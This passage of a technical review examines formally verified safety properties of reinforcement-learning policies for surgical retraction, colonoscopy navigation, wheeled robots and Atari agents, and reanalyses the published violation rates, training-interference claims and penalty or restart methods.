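For each of the eleven limits, two subset policies were trained without it, which gives 22 comparisons with the unpenalised policy. Compliance with the omitted limit improves in ten comparisons, worsens in six and doesn't change in six. Pore and colleagues don't report these counts, which are calculated here from their results.

| Policy | Omitted limits | Improve | Worsen | No change |
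| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x–y | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| z | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Retraction | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The largest changes are huge in both directions:

| Policy | Omitted limit | Unpenalised | Subset policy | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z | Retraction, x low | 11.3 | 100.0 | +88.7 |
| x–y | Approach, z high | 29.8 | 100.0 | +70.2 |
| x–y | Retraction, y high | 0.0 | 49.2 | +49.2 |
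| z | Approach, x low | 91.4 | 14.0 | −77.4 |
| x–y | Retraction, y low | 75.0 | 0.0 | −75.0 |
| z | Retraction, y low | 75.0 | 0.0 | −75.0 |

Penalising only some limits lowered the average violation rate on the omitted ones slightly, from 27.0% without penalties to 24.0%, but greatly increased the rate on some of them. Two of the six increases were from zero. The unpenalised policy satisfied the high y limit and the low z limit of the retraction phase everywhere, while the x–y policy broke the first in about half its region and the z policy broke the second in more than a third.

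Four of the 16 changes are smaller than five percentage points, such as the fall from 7.6% to 7.0% on the high x limit. Of the other 12, seven are improvements and five are deteriorations.

The paper's written summary is more negative than these numbers. It describes the subset policies as having no violations on the properties they trained on and significantly higher rates on the others. But two policies do violate limits they trained on. The z policy breaks the low z limit in 14.3% of its region, and the retraction policy breaks the low x limit in 1.6%. The claim of higher rates is true if it compares omitted limits with trained ones, but a policy can do worse on omitted limits without its training having harmed them. Comparison with the unpenalised policy could reveal such harm, and those results are mixed.

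### Compensation or chance?

Pore and colleagues tentatively suggest that one reason for the high rates may be compensatory behaviour, where optimising for some properties pushes the policy into configurations that are unsafe under others. This would be training interference. They call for further investigation.

In five of the six rises, the opposite limit on the same axis and in the same phase improved. For example, when the x–y policy went to 100% on the high z limit of the approach phase, it fell from 61.5% to 0 on the low one. The corridor robot showed the same pattern when a shift in its preferred direction made one wall safe and the other less safe. During retraction, the z policy was at 100% on the low x limit and 0 on the high one, as one would expect from an arm that always moves towards low x.

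But in four of these five pairs, neither of the two opposite limits was penalised. The x–y policy was trained on x and y in the approach phase, and the shift happened along z. Only the z policy's behaviour on x during retraction looks like a direct case, where one limit was penalised and the rise occurred at the other.

Even this case is doubtful, because the paper groups the properties inconsistently. Its list of policies assigns the high x limit of the retraction phase to the z policy, but its group averages are correct only if both x limits of that phase belong to the retraction policy's group. If training followed the second grouping, the z policy had no penalties in the retraction phase, and this is not a direct case. The count of ten, six and six is the same either way, since both policies lowered the rate on that limit from 20.7% to 0. The paper also labels the approach limit on y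 differently in its two tables, but this makes no difference because every policy scores 0% there.

An indirect effect is still plausible. A penalty in the approach phase can change where the arm grips the fat, which can change the states the policy learns from during retraction. The policy also uses the same network weights near every limit, so an update that changes its behaviour near one limit can change it near the others.

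One comparison gives this idea some support. The retraction policy and the unpenalised policy both learned the approach without penalties on any approach limit, and their scores are close on five of the six approach limits: 86.7% and 91.4% on low x, 7.0% and 7.6% on high x, 32.3% and 29.8% on high z, and 0 for both policies on both y limits. Only low z differs much, at 40.0% and 61.5%. The x–y policy, which did have approach penalties, differs from the unpenalised policy by more than 20 points on three of the six retraction limits. If the rates varied widely between training runs, the close match on the approach limits would be surprising, though less so if the two runs used the same random seed. Pore and colleagues don't give the seeds behind these scores.

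Chance is still a serious alternative explanation for these changes. The paper averages its learning curves over four seeds but reports only one violation rate per policy and property, with no spread. Among Marchesini and colleagues' wheeled robots, the spread across training runs was 23 percentage points for one property. Nine of the 16 changes here are larger, so variation of that size would not easily explain all of them, but surgical policies may vary more. The ten-to-six split in the direction of the changes doesn't rule out chance either, since 16 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. In a later study of simulated colonoscopy, Corsi, Marzari and Pore (2023) found only three entirely safe policies among 300, so a safe score from a single policy is weak evidence about what a training method usually produces.

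Random variation also makes some changes more likely than others. A property with an unusually high violation rate in one run will tend to have a lower one in the next, even without the penalties. A property at 0% can only stay there or get worse. Eight of the 22 comparisons start from 0%. Two of those get worse and the other six stay at 0%, which accounts for every "no change" in the count. Ten of the 14 comparisons that start above 0% improve.

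The subset policies may also have been trained indirectly on some of the omitted limits. The full penalty covers contact between the arm and an organ, and the paper doesn't specify whether the subset policies were trained with that part. If they were, they were still penalized for touching the spine and other organs near limits missing from their lists, and some of the ten improvements would be unsurprising.

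### Inputs that the arm never meets

The swings in violation rate may also be less dramatic in actual use. The distance to the target is one of the policy's inputs, but it is determined by other inputs, the positions of the tip and the target. If a property's region lets the distance vary freely, nearly all the input combinations in it are impossible. The possible ones take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a square. The violation rate then measures almost entirely how the network responds to observations that a working system cannot produce.

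Pore and colleagues plot visited and violating states for 1,000 episodes of the all-limits policy, with the height of the tip against its distance from the target. The visited states lie roughly along a line, and most of the violating states lie away from it, at low heights and fairly large distances.

This matters for the compensation hypothesis because the reward depends only on the states that the policy visits. In the rest of a region, training does not directly shape the network's output, which is a by-product of what the network learned elsewhere. Four of the rates in the table are exactly 100%, so in those cases the policy makes the same kind of mistake at every input in the region. If two actions have similar scores throughout such a region, a small change in the weights could move the rate from 0 to 100% with little effect on how the arm behaves in practice.

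The plot doesn't show that the rises are harmless, because it covers only the safest of the six policies and two of the inputs. The z policy, with its 100% rate on the low x limit, might drive the arm through that limit in every operation, or it might never get near it. Collision counts for each policy would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Were the losses avoidable?

The all-limits policy scores 0% on every limit involved in the six rises. It also does at least as well as the z policy and the retraction policy on the limits each was trained on. Compared with the z policy, it scores 9.4% against 14.3% on the low z limit, and both score 0% on the other two. The gains in those two policies were therefore possible without the rises, whatever caused them.

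The x–y policy is a less clear case. It satisfies the spine limit everywhere, while the all-limits policy breaks it in 24.4% of its region. None of the six policies satisfies both the spine limit and the high z limit of the approach phase. The properties should be compatible, since an arm that stands still at every limit never moves outwards. The study does not show whether a policy can satisfy all eleven properties and still do the task well.

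Pore and colleagues attribute the all-limits policy's remaining violations at the spine limit to the complex shape of the obstacle there, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the x–y policy reached 0% with penalties on just three limits and the z policy reached 14.0% with no penalty on the spine limit at all. Competition from the other penalties may have kept the all-limits policy from doing as well. That would be interference in the other direction, with the properties added to training making one of the original properties harder to satisfy. With one run of each policy, this too could be chance.

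### Weighting properties by importance

A collision with the spine can do more damage than other violations, but a plain average counts them all equally. Pore and colleagues therefore propose weighting the properties according to what surgeons know about the procedure. They expect this could lead to safer behaviour, but they didn't test it.

In their results, such weights could change which policy counts as safer. If the spine limit counts w times as much as each of the other ten, the all-limits policy has a weighted total of 24.4w + 9.4, and the x–y policy has 159.7 for any w, because it never breaks the spine limit. Once w exceeds about 6.2, the x–y policy has the lower total and would count as safer, even though it breaks the high z limit at every input in that region and the high y limit of the retraction phase in half of its region. Whether a surgeon would accept that trade depends on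 what lies beyond those two limits.

The x–y policy also gives a rough idea of what extreme penalty weights would do in training, since it puts full weight on three limits and none on the other eight. A milder weighting might keep the gain at the spine without the losses. But weighting one penalty more heavily guarantees nothing about the other properties, so a designer would still have to verify all eleven limits after changing the weights.

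*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) studies building the geometric constraint into the learning problem itself, as an alternative to adjusting penalties.

### Task performance and later trials

To measure task performance, Pore and colleagues started the arm from each point of a five-by-five grid and recorded how much of the tumour was visible afterwards to a camera in front of it. The average exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 for the unpenalised policy and 0.41 for the all-limits policy, so the violation rate fell from 27% to 3% with almost no loss in task performance. They don't report exposure for the other four policies, so we can't tell whether a subset policy avoided violating some limits by exposing less of the tumour.

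An exposure of 0.41 is also not very good. Both policies do badly when they start near the place where the fat is attached to the body, because they grip the fat there and lift it without uncovering the tumour. The reward depends on the distance to a target rather than on how much of the tumour becomes visible. A policy that exposed more of the tumour might have to work closer to the limits, and making it safe could then reduce exposure by more than 0.01.

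Two years later, Pore's doctoral thesis, *Surgical Subtask Automation for Intraluminal Procedures using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reprinted the violation rates unchanged and added no training runs to the comparison. It repeated the call for further investigation and the proposal to weight the properties, and left tests of the penalised policies on a real robot to future work.

The thesis describes a physical trial of retraction policies trained without the safety penalties. A policy trained in simulation controlled a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the surgical robot, and lifted silicone fat from a model kidney. It reached an average exposure of 0.38. A second policy, which had also learned from 35 human demonstrations, reached 0.90. For the first policy, the researchers skipped starting points near the attachment because gripping the silicone there could tear it.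 The trial is good evidence that the retraction movement transfers from simulation to a real arm, but it provides no evidence about whether the safety scores transfer.

*Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) tests a different approach to safe retraction on a physical robot. The method uses optimisation to choose the gripping point before the arm starts to pull, and it completed most of its trials. From some candidate points, the robot could not finish exposing the tissue within the safety constraints, so safety and the task do conflict at those points.

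*SSP* (2026) adds a safety filter that overrides a learned policy when the robot is about to enter a no-go zone. Its physical experiments include picking up a needle and retrieving gauze with a da Vinci Research Kit. In another experiment, which used a model lung, the robot followed a planned path through a no-go zone when the filter was off and went around the zone when it was on. This kind of filter doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't cause training interference, but there can still be cases where no single action satisfies all the constraints.

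## Colonoscopy, navigation and Atari: comparing many trained policies property by property

Instead of retraining a policy that fails a property, a designer can train many policies from different random starting weights, verify each one against every property, and keep one that passes them all. Selecting a policy doesn't change its weights, so it can't break a property that already held. Because a proof covers every input in the property's region, the chosen policy also can't have passed by luck, which is a common risk when picking the best of many by testing.

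The drawback is that selection can require many policies. If 1% of trained policies satisfy every property, it takes about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one. That share can shrink as more properties are added, depending on whether the same policies tend to satisfy them all. If half of all policies satisfy each of six properties, the share that satisfies all six is one in 64 when the properties are independent, but one in two when the same policies satisfy every property.

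### Steering a capsule through the colon

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) trains policies to steer a small camera capsule through simulated colons. The capsule moves forward at a constant speed, and the policy turns it up, down, left or right, or keeps it straight. The policy's input is the camera image reduced to a four-by-four grid of brightness values between 0 and 1. A bright area usually means the wall is close. Each of the four properties covers one edge of the image. If every square along that edge is at 0.8 or more, and every other square is at 0.6 or less, the policy must not turn towards that edge.

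For ordinary training, the researchers used PPO, the algorithm from the tissue retraction study, with a reward that included a small penalty for touching the wall. For constrained training, they used Lagrangian PPO, which also counts the time steps spent touching the wall and adjusts the penalty on that count to keep its average below a limit, here 500 per run. They trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of four colon models. For each method, they verified the 300 policies that did best at reaching the end and avoiding collisions.

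| Property | Ordinary policies that break it (of 300) | Constrained policies that break it (of 300) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright at the top: do not turn up | 300 | 221 |
| Bright at the bottom: do not turn down | 246 | 198 |
| Bright on the left: do not turn left | 80 | 53 |
| Bright on the right: do not turn right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that pass all four | 0 | 3 |

All 300 ordinarily trained policies break the first property. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the capsule rarely met a bright upper wall in training, so the policies had little chance to learn what to do there. The counts don't show how large the failures are. In one counterexample, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 made the policy choose a safe action. But some violations happen in use. When the researchers plotted where one ordinarily trained policy broke the properties on its way through a colon, many of the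 points lay at sharp bends.

Constrained training lowered the count for every property, although the drop from 167 to 161 could easily be chance. Penalising wall contact in general therefore didn't make one edge safer while making another less safe, at least by this pass-or-fail measure.

Both training methods produced policies that reached the end of all four colons. The constrained policy in the path-length comparison was one of the three policies that pass every property, and it took a shorter path than the ordinary policy in three of the four colons. So the four properties are compatible with each other and, in this simulation, with the task.

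The four properties still seem hard to satisfy together. Among the constrained policies, 26% satisfy the first property, 34% the second, 82% the third and 46% the fourth. If the properties were unrelated, about ten of the 300 policies would satisfy all four, and there would be roughly a 1% chance of seeing three or fewer. Only three do. Some of the properties must therefore tend to fail in policies where others hold, but we can't tell which ones from the published totals.

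### Collisions and endless loops

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) verified 780 policies for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research. Each policy receives seven laser readings and the direction and distance of the target. It can move the robot forward 5 centimetres or turn it 30° left or right on the spot.

The policies came from three learning algorithms. DDQN (double deep Q-network) learns to estimate the return from each action. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly towards actions that led to high returns. PPO combines the two approaches and limits how far each update can change the policy. For each algorithm, the researchers used 52 random seeds and kept five snapshots per seed from different points in training, which gives 260 policies. All of them had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

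Three of the properties forbid driving forward when the robot has room to turn and an obstacle is straight ahead, slightly left or slightly right. The other three concern endless loops. Reaching the target is a liveness property, meaning something that must eventually happen. This is hard to check without a map, so Amir and colleagues checked a weaker requirement, that the robot never gets stuck turning on the spot.

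The robot's laser beams were set 30° apart so that each 30° turn shifts six of the seven readings along by one place. This allowed Marabou, the verifier, to follow a policy through several turns without a model of the room. It searched for a right turn followed by a left turn, and for full circles of 12 turns in one direction. The policy always does the same thing given the same input, so a robot that gets back to where it started will repeat the loop forever.

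| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 of 260 | 254 of 260 | 197 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 of 260 | 255 of 260 | 196 of 260 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 of 260 | 252 of 260 | 207 of 260 |
| Alternating right and left turns | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 259 |
| Full circles to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
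| Full circles to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

The table shows how many policies violate each property, out of those for which Marabou returned an answer. Many of the full-circle checks hit the 12-hour time limit.

A pass in this study is weaker than a full proof, because Marabou counted a violation only if the forbidden action's score exceeded the others by a set margin. For the collision properties, that margin was larger than the gap between the two highest scores in 75% of sampled decisions. A policy could therefore pass even if driving into an obstacle was its highest-scoring action at some inputs. The margin also differed between algorithms, and for loops the researchers divided it by the number of steps, so comparisons across the table are rough.

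Even by this lenient standard, only 28 of the 780 policies pass all three collision checks. Of these, 24 come from PPO and four from Reinforce. If the three properties were unrelated, only about three PPO policies would pass them all, so here the properties clearly do hold together. (The snapshots from one seed are not independent, which makes the evidence weaker than 260 separate policies would.)

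A policy that satisfies one collision property tends to satisfy the others, but this isn't true of the colonoscopy properties. One plausible reason is that all three collision properties forbid the same action, so a policy that rarely chooses "forward" near obstacles will tend to satisfy them all. The colonoscopy properties forbid four different actions, so a policy that turns upward less often has to do something else more often, and that may break another property. Reinforce's results for full circles fit this explanation. Its policies often circle to the right and almost never to the left, as one would expect if they generally turn right more often than left.

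The evidence is mixed on whether avoiding collisions by not driving forward also produces more loops, as might be expected when the only other actions are turns. PPO policies break the collision properties less often than Reinforce policies, but 82% of them can get caught in the alternating loop, compared with 56% for Reinforce. PPO does better on full circles, where 12% of the completed checks find a violation, compared with 31% for Reinforce.

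Only two of the 780 policies pass all six checks, and both were trained with PPO. Given how often PPO policies pass each loop check, two or three of the 24 collision-safe ones would be expected to pass all the loop checks by chance. There is therefore no sign that collision-safe PPO policies are more or less likely than other PPO policies to be safe from loops, but there are too few policies to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

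The two policies that passed every check also behave differently. One will drive forward when an obstacle ahead is just over 0.42 metres away, while the other waits until it has 0.88 metres. The more cautious policy could have trouble reaching a target close to an obstacle, so the checks alone aren't enough to decide which policy to use.

Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that policies they had flagged did misbehave. They also tried to find collisions with a gradient attack, which searches for bad inputs by following the network's slopes. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that Marabou found, so selecting policies with the attack alone would have let many unsafe ones through.

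### Why these patterns don't predict retraining

The collision properties hold in the same policies, but it doesn't follow that fixing one is likely to help the others. The policies in a collection differ because of their seeds and how long they trained. Retraining for a chosen property moves one policy in a particular direction, and the collection may hardly vary in that direction.

The corridor robot, for example, has the policy a(s) = ws + b and must not move left near the left wall (A) or right near the right wall (B). Suppose half of a collection of policies has w = −1 and b = 0.5, which satisfies both properties, and the other half has w = 1 and b = −0.5, which violates both everywhere. A and B are perfectly correlated across this collection. Yet, as calculated earlier, a gradient step that improves A in one of the violating policies makes B worse.

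Two properties can also be negatively correlated across policies even when repairing one doesn't harm the other. Suppose all the policies have w = −1, but half have b = 0.3, which breaks only A, and half have b = 0.7, which breaks only B. Each policy breaks exactly one property, so the correlation is perfectly negative. But raising b from 0.3 to 0.5 repairs A without breaking B.

The snapshots in the navigation study are more relevant here because they follow the same policy through further training. Amir and colleagues counted the cases where a policy satisfied one of the full-circle properties at one snapshot and broke it at a later one. They found 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. PPO's low count makes sense because it limits the size of each change to the policy.

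These policies lost a property even though nobody changed the reward or tried to fix something else. The paper doesn't report whether other properties improved at the same time, so the losses could be interference or drift. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of agents with PPO and another algorithm, TD3, and likewise found that the unsafe parts of the input space move unpredictably during training. An experiment on retraining therefore needs a control group that trains for just as long with the old reward, because ordinary forgetting can otherwise be mistaken for damage from the repair.

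### Forty-three properties for Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in the shooting game Assault. The paper tests seven sets of pretrained agents, which cover five learning algorithms: A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow.

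They ran every agent from 30 starting states, created by letting the game run for varying numbers of steps before the agent took over. The games and agents are otherwise deterministic, so these runs cover everything that can happen from those states. The check is closed-loop and uses the game itself instead of a simplified model. It doesn't cover other starting states, or the random delays and repeated actions that researchers often add to these games.

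An agent passed a check if all 30 runs were safe. With 43 properties and seven sets of agents, there were 301 checks, and the agents passed 72 of them (24%). Average reward correlated well with the share of safe runs (r = 0.69) but left about half of the variation in that share unexplained. Twenty-four properties failed for all the agents, and only four held for all of them. Three of those four are properties that an agent must satisfy to score even 10% of what a human does.

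This correlation is between reward and safety. The collection provides little evidence about whether policies that satisfy one safety property also satisfy others. Agents learn each game separately, and more than half of the games have only one property, so the policies for those games have no second property to compare.

The study does show that some failures could be avoided without lowering the score. Every agent let the gun in Assault overheat, although a brief pause in firing would have prevented it. The researchers added a shield, a program that simulates the next five steps and blocks actions that lead to a violation. With the shield, the DQN and IQN agents satisfied all the properties whose violations come from very recent actions, and average reward rose slightly. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that training leaves these faults in place because fixing them adds so little reward.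 The shield also fixed violations of harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But with or without the shield, DQN had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none for 21. Simulating five steps is not enough for some properties. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins.

### What later work has and hasn't repeated

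The learning algorithms in these three studies all date from 2019 or earlier, and the robot networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of any of the three sets of counts with newer methods. A repeat should be easier now, at least for single decisions. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues found that verifiers based on passing bounds through the network handle large numbers of checks better than exact solvers such as Marabou.

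Most later work addresses other questions. For endoscopy, *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds interventions by human experts to PPO. *ColoACT* (2026) notes that safety concerns keep reinforcement learning for these robots in simulation, where contact with soft tissue is hard to model. The three safe colonoscopy policies have the same limitation. For Atari, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) and *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develop shields that use a learned model of the game, but neither repeats the 43-property analysis.

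Work on the TurtleBot3 has continued. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) penalised back-and-forth turning and two other kinds of wasteful behaviour during training. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods with five seeds each. At every state a robot visited, they computed bounds on the actions the policy could take if its observations were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine actions from that range and counted the state as safe if none of them caused a collision. The bounds are proved, but the collision test covers only a sample of the actions within them.

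RCPO had the lowest average cost from getting too close to obstacles, and 97.4% safe states. The researchers' own method, VIA, which limits the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, had a higher average cost but 99.1% safe states. TD3, which trains with no safety constraint, had 98.4% safe states, more than RCPO, but its policies collided in 15% of runs, compared with 4% for RCPO. A policy can therefore look better or worse depending on which measure of the same kind of danger is used.

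He and colleagues also ran VIA on a physical robot. The share of safe states was 99.2%, almost the same as in simulation, but the share of runs with collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%.

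## Wheeled robots: penalties and restarts based on property violations

Besides selecting among finished policies, researchers have used property violations to change how a policy trains, mostly on small wheeled robots. Several of these studies then verify each property separately, so readers can see whether the scores improved together. They all involve researchers from the University of Verona, so they are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

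### The task

In mapless navigation, a robot must reach a target without a map of the room. It receives only the target's distance and direction and a few laser readings, so it can't plan a route and has to react to whatever is nearby. Marchesini and colleagues built their arenas in Unity, a game engine that connects to the Robot Operating System, which lets them load a policy trained in simulation onto a TurtleBot3.

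The training arenas measure four metres by four, and a run lasts at most 500 steps. Some arenas contain fixed blocks, and others contain cylinders that keep moving to random positions. In one version of each arena, a collision ends the run. In the other, the robot passes through the obstacle and can collide many times in a run. The results below come from the pass-through arenas.

### Penalising choices across a whole region

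An ordinary collision penalty marks one action in one state as bad. The robot may have to crash in many similar states before the policy learns to avoid them all. Marchesini and colleagues instead estimate how often the policy would choose the unsafe action across the surrounding region:

1. Find every property whose region contains the robot's current state. If the robot has just done something unsafe, add a temporary property that forbids that action in a small box around the state.
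2. Draw the same number of random points from each of these regions.
3. Run the policy on all the points and count those where it chooses the forbidden action.
4. Divide the count by the total number of points and subtract the result from the reward.

Suppose the robot is close to obstacles in front and on the left, and the method samples 100 points from each region. If the policy drives forward at 30 of the front points and turns left at 10 of the left points, it makes 40 unsafe choices out of 200, so the reward falls by 0.2. The reward would fall by the same amount if the policy drove forward at 40 front points and never turned left at the left points. Like a sum of violation rates, the penalty can stay the same when one property improves and the other gets worse.

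The penalty from the hand-written properties also depends on what the policy would do across the region, rather than on the action the robot just took. PPO learns by comparing the rewards that follow different actions, so this penalty should mainly teach the robot to avoid the risky regions, while the verifier scores what the policy does inside them.

Exact verification is too slow to repeat as the policy changes during training. A thousand exact checks with ProVe would take nearly two days, while a thousand sampled estimates take about a minute. Sampled estimates are not proofs, so the researchers ran an exact verifier on the finished policies.

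They compared four versions of PPO, with ten training runs each: no penalty, a collision penalty, the violation penalty, and Lagrangian PPO, the constrained method from the colonoscopy study. These are the verified violation rates in the arena with fixed obstacles:

| Property | No penalty | Collision penalty | Violation penalty | Lagrangian PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle in front: do not go forward | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
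| Obstacle on the left: do not turn left | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Obstacle on the right: do not turn right | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

(The paper gives the Lagrangian sum as 1.21, but the three entries add up to 1.17.) The violation penalty lowers all three rates by only 0.02 to 0.08 compared with no penalty. The spreads across runs are 0.07 to 0.16, so chance could explain these differences.

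With moving obstacles, the gains are much larger at the sides. The violation penalty lowers the left rate from 0.36 to 0.05 and the right rate from 0.40 to 0.04, but the front rate only from 0.24 to 0.22. The gains at the sides didn't noticeably harm or help the front property. Lagrangian PPO has the lowest front rate, 0.08, but it didn't learn to navigate effectively in that arena, and a policy that makes little progress can easily avoid driving into obstacles.

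The researchers then took the best policy from each run and tested it in a larger arena that none of the policies had trained in. The last column here divides collisions by goals reached:

| Training | Goals reached | Collisions | Collisions per goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

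The violation penalty cut collisions by about two thirds, but the robot reached 23% fewer goals. Lagrangian PPO had about as many collisions and reached a third as many goals. The paper gives one violation score per method for this arena, not a score for each property.

The hand-written list also missed many of the unsafe states that the robot reached in training. On average, fewer than one of its properties applied to each such state. The temporary properties filled those gaps. On a simulated drone, where good rules are hard to write by hand, the researchers used only temporary properties, and the violation penalty still gave the best balance between reward and safety.

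### CROP: collecting properties during training

*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) turns this idea into a method called CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties). After a collision, CROP takes the state from one step earlier and the action that followed, then forbids that action within a small box next to that state.

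CROP then replaces similar boxes that forbid the same action with the smallest box that contains both. It treats two boxes as different if they are more than 0.1 apart on some input and at least one of them puts that input in a danger range, such as a laser reading below 0.09. This keeps a collision beside a wall separate from one in open space. CROP draws 10,000 points from each box to calculate the penalty, and clears its list at the start of every run.

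Merging can extend a rule well beyond the collisions that produced it. Suppose one box covers 0 to 0.05 on each of two inputs, and another covers 0.05 to 0.1 on both. The merged box covers 0 to 0.1 on both inputs, and half of it lies outside the original boxes. With ten such inputs, more than 99% of the merged box lies outside them. The rule may then forbid some safe choices in the added space.

To test CROP, Marzari and colleagues verified the trained policies on five fixed properties that CROP had not received. They compared it with a collision penalty, Lagrangian PPO, and a violation penalty that used hand-written rules, including rules for obstacles in front and at the sides. The robot had 21 laser readings covering all directions and could choose to stand still. The table gives the verified violations for three of the methods:

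| Obstacle position | Moving: collision penalty | Moving: hand-written rules | Moving: CROP | Fixed: collision penalty | Fixed: hand-written rules | Fixed: CROP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Right | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Left | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Front right | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
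| Front left | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 2.17 | 1.83 | 1.66 | 2.58 | 1.89 | 1.74 |

The paper labels these numbers as percentages, but similar numbers in the earlier violation-penalty study appear to be fractions between 0 and 1. The comparison between methods is the same either way.

CROP scores lower than the collision penalty in all ten comparisons. This is encouraging because gains on the collected properties carried over to properties outside training. But both sets of properties concern driving or turning towards nearby obstacles, so the result doesn't show what would happen to an unrelated property.

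In both arenas, CROP does better than the hand-written rules on the front and the two diagonals but worse on the left and right. It may do worse there because it learns only from collisions. A robot that turns on the spot doesn't move into the wall beside it, so CROP may collect few rules against turning towards walls. But the differences on the left and right are only 0.03 to 0.07, smaller than the spreads across runs.

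The front rate also rises in some cases where the sum falls. With fixed obstacles, the hand-written rules lower the sum from 2.58 to 1.89 compared with the collision penalty, but raise the front rate from 0.30 to 0.40. With moving obstacles, Lagrangian PPO lowers the sum from 2.17 to 2.03 but raises the front rate from 0.20 to 0.29. This could be training interference, since a policy that turns towards walls less often may drive forward more often.

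The evidence for that is weak. If the published spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, the Lagrangian rise is about 2.6 times its standard error. That would be notable in a single planned comparison, but this is one of 30 comparisons with the collision penalty. The same method also lowered the front rate slightly in the other arena.

The results in an unseen arena are harder to explain:

| Training | Goals reached | Collisions |
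| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Policies trained with the hand-written rules had the second-lowest verified sum in both training arenas, yet they collided about 47 times as often as CROP's. The paper doesn't discuss this. The robot may have got stuck inside obstacles and registered a new collision at every step, or the number may be a misprint. If the number is correct, a low violation rate in the training arenas failed to predict safe behaviour in a new place.

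Marzari and colleagues also translate reductions in the training penalty into "fewer collisions", such as 11,740 fewer than with the collision penalty. That figure counts sampled points where the policy would have made an unsafe choice, not crashes.

### Restarting from earlier failures

A designer can also keep the same reward but change where training runs begin. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this method, called ε-retrain, on four tasks. When the robot collides, the method stores a small box around the preceding state as a "retrain area". It merges two areas if the ends of their intervals differ by no more than a set threshold on every input.

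Each run starts in a situation from a randomly chosen retrain area with probability ε, and otherwise from an ordinary random position. ε starts at 1 and decreases during training to a minimum, which was 0.5 in the best setting the researchers found. With that setting, at least half of the runs start near an earlier failure, even late in training. The retrain areas come from collisions in simulation, not from a verifier's counterexamples.

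The paper's guarantee extends a result behind TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each update. For a new policy,

return ≥ L − C·D, where C = 4kγ/(1 − γ)².

L is a prediction of the new policy's return, based on runs of the old one. D measures the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities at any state, and γ is the discount factor. The number k is the largest gain or loss in expected return from taking one particular action and then following the policy as usual. If L exceeds the old policy's return by more than C·D, the new policy must have a higher return. (One formula in the paper has 1 − γ² in the denominator, but the derivation leads to (1 − γ)².)

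With mixed starting points, k becomes (1 − ε)k + εk′, where k′ is the corresponding maximum for runs that begin in retrain areas. Ordinary runs can start anywhere, including in those areas, so k′ can't be larger than k, and the bound is at least as tight as before.

This guarantee covers return but not the safety properties, and it applies to the average over the mixed starting points. If ε is 0.5, an update that lowers the return from ordinary starts by 1 and raises the return from retrain areas by 2 still raises the average. According to a footnote, the theory behind TRPO doesn't hold for most practical deep learning algorithms. The conference version, *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025), repeats this warning.

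The method also needs a simulator that can return to chosen states and a signal that marks unsafe steps. It assumes that states near a failure are risky, which isn't always true. In a power network, small changes can have very different effects, so the researchers stored exact states instead of boxes.

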